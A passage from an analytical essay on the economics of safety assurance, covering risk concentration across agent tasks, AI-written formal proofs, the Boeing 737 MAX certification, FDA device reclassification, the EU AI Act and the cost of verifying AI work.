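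Gooen (2026) replies in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that this assumes the company pays the tax on everything its systems do. If catastrophic risk comes from a small share of tasks, a company could use slow, expensive and heavily vetted agents for those and ordinary agents for the rest. Averaged over all actions, the extra cost is the share handled by the vetted agents multiplied by the extra cost of each action they take.

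| Share of actions treated | 10 times the normal cost | 100 times the normal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% extra | 10% extra |
| 1% | 9% extra | 99% extra |
| 10% | 90% extra | 990% extra |

A company could probably accept most of the first row. Aviation already does something similar by requiring level A only for software that could bring down an aircraft. In the earlier example of an agent with 200 task types, concentrating on the ten dangerous ones cut the testing cost from $300 million to $15 million.

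Someone has to pick out the critical tasks, and Gooen offers two ways to do it. One is to get better at recognising them, starting with obvious cases such as a major company's database migration. The other is to design work so that the critical steps pass through a few places, as when companies give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send requests.

False alarms can make the recognition method expensive. Suppose 0.1% of actions are critical, and the program that sorts them also flags 1% of harmless ones. If each flagged action costs 100 times the normal amount, the false alarms raise the added cost from 10% to about 109% of the cost of running the system without the extra protection. Any critical actions the program misses go to the cheap agent without that protection, so the program is itself safety-critical and needs its own evidence. Routing the work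 through a few controlled points avoids much of this, because access rights then separate critical actions from harmless ones.

The saving also depends on how concentrated the risk is. If 0.1% of actions carry 90% of the risk, and the expensive agents eliminate nearly all of that risk, the company cuts its total risk by almost 90%. If those actions carry only 20% of the risk, the extra cost is the same but about 80% of the risk remains. Gooen acknowledges that risk might be too widely spread for the method to work, but doesn't expect this, given reasonable effort.

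There is some reason to worry that an agent's risk is spread across its tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby note that complex systems often fail because of unexpected interactions between parts that are each working correctly, citing Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes among their examples. An agent could similarly cause harm through steps that all look routine, such as acting on a forged payment instruction in an email. If a company used its expensive agent only for the payment, that agent might check the amount carefully but trust the account number that a cheaper agent had saved. Nobody has measured how an agent's risk is distributed across its tasks, so this argument rests on judgement.

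Spending 100 times as much on an action doesn't show that the action is 100 times safer. The developer still has to prove that the more expensive agent works better, but can limit the tests to the critical tasks.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal mathematical proof can support a stronger claim than testing because it covers every case within its assumptions. Until recently few projects could afford it, but its cost has fallen sharply.

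The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. Proving that the code matched its specification took about 22 person-years, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). At 220 working days a year, that is fewer than two lines of code per person per day, compared with 3–12 for level A avionics software. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that the whole development came to some 200,000 lines of proof and supporting material, and that verifying the system again after one new feature took about a person-year. A study of seL4 and other large projects suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a specification ten times as long would need a proof 100 times as long.

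AI agents now write proofs of this kind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used them to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including building the framework, or a little over half a person-year if both researchers worked on it full-time. It produced about 1.6 million lines of proof and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. They have since moved the whole development to a different proof assistant (a program that checks such proofs), so redoing a large proof may no longer be the obstacle it was for seL4.

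AI doesn't account for the whole difference, because the two projects proved different things and the later one could use tools that the seL4 team didn't have. The xv6 proof shows that the system never produces a wrong output for the commands the proof covers, but it would also hold for a system that produced no output at all. It doesn't rule out one program spying on another, and it assumes that the researchers' model of the hardware is correct.

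Mathematicians saw even larger savings in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant for the same job. The agents produced 13 million lines and about six billion tokens (fragments of text). At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000, not counting the text the agents read. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to check the classification of finite simple groups, which originally filled about 15,000 pages. They had to resolve 34 significant departures from the published record.

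People need to read the statement that each of these proofs establishes but not the proof itself, because a small, trusted program checks every step. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and a public library already contained a formal version of the statement, so Anthropic could confirm by computer that its agents had proved the right one. An operating system is harder to specify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), generative AI has made candidate proofs cheaper to produce but hasn't, by itself, changed the cost of trusting them.

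The saving is therefore largest for components with a short, precise specification. *LLM2Cert* (2026) used AI to write machine-checked certificates of properties such as stability and safety for 105 systems. It succeeded on 81 of them, taking an average of eight minutes and about 15,000 tokens for each success, which would cost less than a dollar at the same assumed price. Developers could specify and prove the motorway monitor's braking rule in this way, although the proof wouldn't show that the radar had detected the car ahead. Faster proof-writing doesn't help to show that an agent handles someone's correspondence well, because nobody has a formal statement of what that means.

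### Checking answers one at a time

A developer who can't prove that a model is always right can still check individual answers. Koomullil proposes attaching a certificate to each answer, with formal proofs about the structured steps around the model. In one example, an assistant recommends a drug and reports 95% support for its reasoning, even though the drug's label contradicts the assistant's claim about the patient's kidneys. A certificate that counts evidence both for and against each statement would block that recommendation. In a test on general-knowledge questions, the method caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers.

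Once a certificate exists, anyone can recheck it in well under a second. Koomullil gives a rough upper bound for the cost of producing one, 5 to 20 times that of generating the answer alone, but didn't measure it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests how hard it is to verify AI-written misinformation. For articles produced by one method, generation cost 2.8 cents each and an AI fact-checker cost an estimated 23 cents, about eight times as much. Fact-checking an article differs from proving something about an answer, so this comparison shows only that Koomullil's range is plausible.

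The developer could afford a 20-fold cost for a few critical answers. Certifying one answer in every 1,000 would raise the total bill by about 2%. But the certificate depends on another AI model's judgement of whether a passage supports a statement, and if that judgement is wrong, the certified answer can still be wrong about the patient. Koomullil also excludes open-ended writing, where almost nothing can be proved except that the output has the right format.

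### Work that still needs judgement

Much of assurance is deciding what to prove. Someone has to judge whether a hazard analysis has missed anything, whether a test resembles real use and which risks deserve more work. AI has been much less reliable at a similar kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asked which was better, and scored the answers against experienced researchers' preferences. In August 2026 the best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

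The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have been no better than chance. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs were part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time. Reviewing a safety case is a different task from choosing between research proposals, but both involve weighing arguments that no program can check.

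If AI keeps improving faster at proof than at judgement, it could widen the gap in assurance costs between narrow and general systems. Suppose a motorway monitor costs $10 million to assure and AI can automate 80% of the work, while a general agent costs $100 million and AI can automate 10%. If automation makes the automated work 95% cheaper, the monitor's cost falls to $2.4 million and the agent's to $90.5 million. The agent then costs about 38 times as much to assure as the monitor, up from ten times. Better AI judgement would narrow the gap, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with human researchers on their test.

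## How have developers in regulated industries responded to the cost?

When cheaper methods don't reduce the cost of assurance enough, a developer can change the product or its claims about the product. Suppose a car maker has built a motorway driving system that lets the driver look away, and finds that the safety case costs too much. The car maker has five options.

| Response | What the car maker could do | What happens to the safety claim |
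|---|---|---|
| Make the design easier to assure | Add a separate radar and a simple braking program | Stays the same but costs less to support |
| Narrow the scope | Let the system drive only in traffic jams | Covers fewer situations |
| Reclassify the product | Require the driver to watch the road | Depends partly on the driver |
| Extend an old approval | Present the system as an update to an approved cruise control | Relies on old evidence for whatever hasn't changed |
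| Withdraw the product | Sell the car without it | Disappears |

Only the first option gives customers the same product with the same confidence in its safety.

Companies have responded in all five ways, but it is hard to tell how often the cost of assurance was the reason. The cost was the reason if the company would have acted differently had assurance been free. But companies also drop products that cost too much to build or that few people want, and they rarely publish their reasoning. Boeing is an exception, because Congress obtained its internal documents after two crashes.

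### A 1967 certificate for a 2017 aircraft

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. Fifty years later it approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth aircraft derived from that design, by amending the original certificate. Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, after two crashes within five months had killed 346 people. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the fullest account of how Boeing got the MAX approved, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

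To get an amended certificate, a manufacturer only has to show that its changes, and any parts of the aircraft they affect, comply with the rules. The regulator doesn't re-examine the rest, which keeps its existing approval. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous 737, and the FAA decided that the MAX was different enough to come under current rules instead of older ones. Even when current rules apply, a manufacturer can ask for exceptions for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect, or where complying would add little safety or be impractical.

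The FAA granted Boeing an exception that let it avoid installing a modern crew alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Such systems have been common on newly certified airliners since 1982. In a June 2012 presentation, a Boeing employee warned that complying with the current rule would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. The presentation proposed seeking the exception on the grounds that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and suggested asking finance staff "how to structure our cost story". Some experts think the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes, when several warnings went off at once.

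An international panel of aviation authorities later reviewed the approval and concluded that the process had worked for individual changes but had not adequately covered their combined effect, including the effect on the crew. The m·d term in the earlier cost function is the cost of checking these interactions. An amended certificate saves money partly because the manufacturer does less of that checking.

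Experts interviewed by a special committee of the US Department of Transportation all said that a new certificate would not have made the MAX safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features. The alerting system was one such feature, although nobody can show that it would have prevented either crash.

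Boeing decided to update the 737 mostly because of competition. In January 2011, the head of its airliner division told staff that the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned the company that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August. A new aircraft would have taken longer to design, build and certify than an update. The committee's account doesn't separate the cost of certification from the costs of design and production, but certification costs influenced what Boeing did next much more clearly.

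### A million dollars an aircraft

The FAA grades the training pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft on a scale from A to E. Level B can be a lecture or a computer course, while level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than 16 hours of level B training. The FAA eventually approved a computer course that took about two hours.

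Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to give Southwest Airlines back at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required such training. (Elsewhere the committee describes the condition more broadly, as Southwest's pilots being unable for any reason to fly both versions of the 737 interchangeably.) Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, or almost $400 million if Southwest used all its options. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million penalty would have taken about 7–8% of the profit on Southwest's aircraft.

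The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature that calculates the aircraft's speed as a check on the measured value. Managers refused because of the cost and because the indicator might have led to a requirement for simulator training.

The same concern affected how Boeing described new software. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushes the nose down. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty sensor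 made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the software. They warned in their notes that emphasising it as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". An entry in a company database also contained a complaint that "every new buzzword" meant paying for changes to manuals and training. The group decided to use the name MCAS internally and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

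Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in 2020 that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, by name and as a new system. The committee's staff accept that Boeing didn't hide MCAS from regulators and that the software is technically part of the speed trim system, but they object to how Boeing presented it. The international panel found that the FAA had received the information in fragments across separate groups. The panel believed that if technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a separate paper on it. That paper would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

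In March 2016 senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing also didn't reanalyse what would happen if the redesigned system failed.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The rules didn't require Boeing to share the result with the FAA, and the company found no record of having done so.

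Boeing therefore extended an old approval, and it also did something close to reclassification by describing a new function as part of an old one. The notes show that Boeing chose that description partly to avoid assurance and training costs, but they don't show that a different description would have prevented the crashes.

Boeing also saved money by testing less. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics, worth $300,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. By January 2020 the crashes had cost the company almost $19 billion, nearly 50 times the largest possible penalty under the Southwest contract. Avoiding that penalty made financial sense only if it added less than about 2 percentage points to the chance of such a disaster. Boeing now recommends simulator training for all MAX pilots.

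### A $500 instrument that cost $5,000

MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. Many small aircraft had no angle-of-attack indicator, an instrument that shows pilots this angle and warns them when they are close to stalling. According to Avionics Today (2014), the FAA attributed nearly 40% of fatal accidents in general aviation, which includes most private flying, to loss of control, mainly from stalls.

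Greg Bowles of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association told the publication that installing an indicator cost about $500 on average without certification paperwork or oversight. With certification, it cost $5,000 or more and involved long delays. If he was right, certification made up at least 90% of what the owner of a certified aircraft paid.

Low sales can produce a gap like that. If approval costs $450,000 and the maker sells 100 indicators, approval adds $4,500 to the price of each. If it sells 10,000, approval adds only $45. The indicator has one job, so generality doesn't explain the cost. Criticality doesn't fully explain it either, because the indicator supplements the aircraft's existing airspeed indicator and stall warning. A false reading could still mislead a pilot, but an aircraft without the indicator can also stall.

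In February 2014 the FAA made approval easier by letting manufacturers build the indicator to an industry standard and apply by certifying that the design met it. This approach resembles the prescriptive standards described at the start.

Avionics Today called regulatory costs the main barrier to installing the indicators, and the FAA's administrator said the new policy had removed major barriers. However, Bowles's association represents manufacturers, and he gave only averages. Prices and sales after 2014 would be a stronger test. If certification had kept indicators out of small aircraft, prices should have fallen towards $500 and sales should have risen. If prices fell but few owners bought an indicator, weak demand was also part of the problem.

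### Giving the road back to the driver

In 2024, BMW introduced a Level 3 system, which lets the driver stop watching the road. Two years later, it planned to drop the system from its 7 Series, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. Mercedes-Benz had recently paused its own Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, and Stellantis has also shelved one.

BMW's replacement is a Level 2 system that it already sells on another model, the iX3.

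| | Level 3 system | Level 2 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The car | The driver |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Roads | Motorways | Motorways, with some functions in cities |
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450 on the iX3, and probably similar on the 7 Series |

Mercedes-Benz made a similar change. Its new system helps with driving from door to door, but the driver has to supervise. Both companies have withdrawn a narrow product and now offer a broader one in a category where the maker has to prove less. The new category still requires approval, and BMW's certification lets it offer its system in 60 countries.

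According to electrive, BMW dropped the Level 3 system because it needs lidar, an expensive laser sensor, and because drivers could use the system in only a few situations. The article doesn't mention validation or liability.

But those reasons are partly about assurance. A Level 3 maker can't count on the driver to notice when a camera misses something, so an extra type of sensor helps support the safety claim. The low speed limit also helps, because a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h during a ten-second handover warning like Drive Pilot's, compared with 361 metres at 130 km/h. The limit also means that buyers pay €6,000 for a system that mainly lets them read emails in traffic jams.

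A maker needs many buyers to cover the cost of development. By a rough calculation, it would have to sell the €6,000 option to more than 200,000 buyers to take in the $1.5 billion that a Level 3 system may cost to develop. A supervised system costs about half as much to develop, but at €1,450 it would need more than 400,000 buyers. Those buyers may still be easier to find, because the maker can offer the system on cheaper models and it is useful on most trips. The development costs are industry estimates, not BMW's own figures, and the calculation leaves out the hardware in each car.

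The cost of assurance probably contributed to the withdrawals, but weak demand and expensive hardware could have been enough to cause them. The Level 3 system worked only in slow traffic, and free lidar would not have changed that. Without the costs of validation and legal risk, BMW might have raised the system's speed limit and attracted more buyers, although it would still have needed sensors with a long enough range.

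### One network or several

Car makers also choose between designs that may differ in how easy they are to assure. In a modular driving system, separate parts find objects, predict how they will move and plan the car's path. An end-to-end system uses one large neural network for all three tasks.

Supporters of modular designs argue that engineers can set a requirement for each part and check it separately. SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians is one such requirement, and it would be hard to apply to a network that doesn't output pedestrian detections. After an accident, engineers can look for the part that failed. They can also build a monitor that compares the list of detected objects with radar readings.

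Checking parts separately can take more tests than checking the whole system. Suppose a modular system has one part for seeing and one for planning, and each is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 situations. By the 3/p rule, each part needs 30,000 trials without a failure, or 60,000 in total. An end-to-end system with the same combined limit of two failures in 10,000 needs only 15,000.

But the modular trials can be much cheaper. The vision part can be tested on labelled pictures, and the planner needs only lists of objects and their positions. Testers have to run the whole end-to-end network through realistic drives, in which the images respond to the car's movements. At invented prices of $0.10 for a picture, $0.01 for a planning problem and $10 for a simulated drive, the modular tests cost $3,300 and the end-to-end tests cost $150,000. A maker that changes only the planner can repeat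 the planner's tests for $300.

Supporters of end-to-end designs reply that this saving depends on the parts working as well together as they do separately. Information gets lost when one part passes its output to the next. For example, a list of objects might include a pedestrian's position but not that she is looking at her phone. Separate tests of detection and planning could also miss a failure like the one in the 2018 Uber crash, where the sensors detected a pedestrian but the software kept reclassifying her.

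They can also point out that a modular system needs a neural network for perception, so its developer still faces the difficulty of assuring one. A developer that wants to show how often its cars crash has to drive the same number of miles with either design.

A maker can combine some of the benefits by training one network both to drive and to list the objects it detects, which gives engineers something to check. But the list may be accurate even if the network didn't use it when deciding to brake.

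The case for a modular design is stronger when nobody is watching the road, because the maker then needs evidence of failure rates too low to confirm by road testing alone. This fits the doubts McKinsey's experts had about purely end-to-end systems above Level 3. Moving from Level 3 back to Level 2 therefore also weakens the reason to choose a design that is easier to assure.

### When the regulator lowers the requirement

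The best evidence on whether assurance costs affect what companies develop comes from medical devices. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower risk class, which reduces what every company has to prove to sell one. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied two groups of these changes. The FDA moved 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses for daily wear, from high to moderate risk, and another 56, such as ventilator tubing, from moderate to low risk, where companies generally only have to register their facilities.

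Rogers compared each type of reclassified device with similar types whose class stayed the same. Suppose patents for a reclassified device rise from 8 to 24 a year, while patents for similar devices rise from 8 to 10. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimated effect of 14 extra patents a year. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Rogers found no sign that they had been diverging before the changes, and repeated the analysis with three different comparison groups.

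| | High to moderate risk | Moderate to low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Companies new to the field | Up 600%, counted from FDA applications | Up 72%, counted from patents |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Patients going to hospital after device problems | Possible rise, not statistically significant | Down 61–71% |

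Some of the percentages look large because the starting numbers were small. Before the move from high to moderate risk, an average of 0.1 new companies a year applied to sell each type of device. A 600% increase raises that to about 0.7, or roughly two new companies every three years.

The timing suggests that the cost of approval had been holding products back. After the FDA moved a type of device to moderate risk, applications jumped immediately, while patents rose gradually over several years. Companies can't invent and test a device that quickly, so some of the early applications were probably for products they had already developed or were selling in Europe. The gradual rise in patents suggests that companies also started new research.

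Companies with little experience of FDA approval responded most. Applications from the least experienced quarter rose by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This fits the fixed cost F in the earlier cost function, since experienced companies already have staff who know the process.

Developers can also petition the FDA for reclassification. In the long run, patents rose more than twice as much after these petitions as after reclassifications that the FDA started. But companies are more likely to petition when they already plan to develop new products, so Rogers left these cases out of the main results.

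### Did lighter review make devices safer?

The fall in injuries from low-risk devices is surprising, because companies no longer had to prove as much before selling them. Rogers attributes it mainly to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the makers of many moderate-risk devices some protection against lawsuits. When the FDA reclassified a device as low-risk, its maker lost that protection and had more reason to prevent injuries.

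Two results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more to lose in court than small ones that can declare bankruptcy. When the FDA moved another group of devices to low risk in 2015, after such protection had already gone, safety did not change detectably. If Rogers is right, legal liability after sale replaced assurance before it, which changed how companies paid for safety.

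Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, questioned the injury data in an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database began including reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the reclassifications to low risk happened around the same time. Reports from before the expansion may therefore be a poor guide to how two types of device would have compared afterwards.

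The 2025 version addresses part of this problem. It reports similar results when it divides injuries by the number of procedures, although that was possible for only 15 of the 56 low-risk types. Rogers also argues that a change in reporting should have affected the 2015 group as well. That is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the 2015 change came long after the database had expanded. The patent findings are more secure because they don't depend on injury reports.

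Some results have also changed between versions. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported that reclassifying devices from high to moderate risk increased the number of new manufacturers by 1,000% and cut the prices of related procedures by about 35%. The 2025 version reports a 600% increase in new companies and no clear change in prices for that group. It finds a similar price drop only for devices reclassified to low risk.

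Rogers estimates that reclassification produces benefits of about $53 million a year per device type, based on the value of the extra patents. Fiedler had doubted whether an earlier calculation of this kind properly accounted for the cost of research, and noted that it left out other changes in device quality.

The FDA chose devices that had caused relatively little harm, so the results don't predict what would happen if it relaxed the rules for pacemakers. Rogers also estimates that the share of reported problems that were serious tended to fall only for devices in use for more than about 30 years when they moved to moderate risk, or about 63 years when they moved to low risk. By then, doctors and engineers have seen most of the ways a device can fail. A new kind of device has no such record, and the FDA normally puts it in the high-risk class unless the company can justify a lower one.

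## Does the same pressure shape which general AI systems are deployed?

Makers of medical devices have to satisfy the FDA, at least to some degree, before they can sell them. Developers of general AI systems often don't have to satisfy a regulator first, because most safety laws base a company's duties on the use it claims for its product. If a company doesn't claim a sensitive use, it doesn't need the evidence that a narrow product for that use would require, even though people can still use its product that way.

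### Health advice without a health claim

Under American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Aidoc needed clearance because it sells its software for finding 11 conditions on scans. One of them is appendicitis, which anyone with stomach pain can also ask a chatbot about.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records. OpenAI said in its announcement that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

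That same January, the FDA changed the limits of its oversight by revising two guidance documents. One covers low-risk wellness products, such as fitness trackers. The other covers software that helps health professionals make decisions. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, provided the professional can review the basis for its advice. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner presented the revisions as a way to promote innovation in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI. They also call it unusual for the agency to skip public comment on changes of this size.

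Law firms disagree about how much changed. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* describes an intent to relax restrictions on wearables and other low-risk products and lists AI chatbots among the technologies affected. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* finds more flexibility in some areas but no wholesale revision.

Under either reading, what a company claims about its product still matters. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says that a low-risk product can come under FDA oversight if its labelling or functions suggest clinical decisions or refer to diseases. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* says that the FDA is more likely to treat software as a device if clinicians can't see how it works. This is a problem for companies that sell a language model as a diagnostic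 assistant for doctors. A company that offers the same model as a general assistant avoids most of the problem by claiming less, much as a car maker does when it asks the driver to keep watching the road.

The FDA's August discussion paper suggests testing broader medical products in two stages, an approach loosely based on how physicians train. A developer would first run the product through benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. This might suit a general medical assistant better than a separate study for every condition. The proposal drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's way of grading risk but asks the FDA to exclude tools outside the legal definition of a device. Under that limit,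 the new tests would apply to generative products sold as medical devices but not to general chatbots.

### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also regulates many systems by their use. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties that depend on the models' capabilities.

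According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850–40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. For a start-up that earns €200,000 a year from CV-sorting software, that is 12–20% of annual revenue. For a company that earns €200 million a year, complying separately for 20 uses at the top of that range would cost about €800,000, or 0.4% of annual revenue.

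The estimate covers meeting the law's requirements, which may be much cheaper than reaching equal confidence in every use. A large developer therefore has little reason to redesign a general assistant because of compliance costs. It has more reason to avoid high-risk uses if it can't produce convincing evidence for them at a reasonable cost.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The timetable below comes from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

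| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The last two dates are later than in the original law. The EU's governments gave final approval to the change in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason for the change was that Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards developers are supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Developers who follow a published standard can presume they comply with the requirements it covers, while others have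 to guess what evidence will be enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU postponed its demands on high-risk systems but left them excessive.

Because of the delay, nobody can yet observe how these duties affect what developers build. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would determine a system's intended purpose from its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) explains that if these present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Freshfields notes that an exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough.

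This would stop a company from advertising an assistant for every use while disclaiming the risky ones in small print. The company could still exclude those uses consistently, which is much cheaper than assuring them. If a recruiter used the assistant to rank candidates anyway, the recruiter might take on the legal duties of a provider, according to DLA Piper (2026). The duties would then fall on someone who knows very little about how the developer trained and tested the model.

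### When checking costs more than doing the work

Gaps in the law let companies deploy systems with little assurance, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic reason why they would want to. In their model, every task has two costs:

Cost to automate = i / K

Cost to verify = w × t / S

Here, i is the difficulty of automating the task, and K is the computing power and knowledge available to do it. On the second line, w is an expert's wage, t is how long an error takes to become apparent, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some mistakes in milliseconds, while an investor may need years to find out that a start-up was a bad bet. The model counts the whole wait as a cost because someone remains responsible for the outcome throughout.

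A company automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage w. It can afford to verify the result when that costs less than a budget B, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two limits divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

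Suppose there are 100 equally common tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest, and a person charges $100 to do any one of them. Harder tasks take longer to check, so checking task number n costs $2n. A company with a budget of $100 per check can afford to check only tasks 1 to 50.

| Situation | Tasks worth automating | Tasks affordable to check | Automated tasks without an affordable check |
|---|---|---|---|
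| An agent does task n for $4n | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| The price falls to $2n | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The price falls to $n | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Experts also lose a fifth of their experience | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| They keep it, and the budget rises to $150 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| The budget stays at $100, but errors show up in half the time | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Cheaper agents become a problem once they are worth using on tasks that people can't afford to check. Each further price cut then adds unverified work. Catalini and colleagues also expect workers to become less experienced, because junior staff learn to spot errors by doing the routine work that agents take over.

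The budget for checks can be small. In Utah's acne pilot, a single doctor's check might cost more than a month of the cheapest subscription.

### What would count against the model

The model's main prediction follows almost directly from its assumptions that computing power grows without limit, that verification depends on scarce human experience, and that companies deploy agents wherever automation is cheap, even if they can't afford to check the work. In reality, a company that expected expensive mistakes might keep paying people to do those tasks.

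The definition of verification also makes the prediction easier to defend. Catalini and colleagues count any check a program can do, such as running a test on some code, as part of doing the task rather than as verification. AI has made computer-checked proofs far cheaper, but the model can treat this as an improvement in automation rather than a fall in the cost of verification. They consider having one AI check another, but expect the two to share blind spots, which would make companies feel safer than they are.

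Records from companies that use agents could test these assumptions. It would count against the model if the cost of finding a serious error had fallen as fast as the cost of the agents' work, while people still found the same share of errors. It would also count against the model if companies regularly held back cheap agents because they couldn't check them, or if serious errors per task fell while human review shrank.

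Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits the model, but those products may also have been the easiest to build. The paper gives no estimate of how much unverified work agents do now.

### Waiting while rivals continue

Competition can reduce the verification budget further. A developer that takes three more months to gather evidence loses three months of sales and may lose customers permanently.

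When Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February 2026, it argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. This is plausible when rivals are close behind. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and then nobody pauses. The argument also depends on the untested assumption that a pause wouldn't persuade anyone else to follow.

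Shared limits would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Every developer would then have to pay for evidence at the same points. Such an agreement needs a measure of ability, and Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity.

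Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

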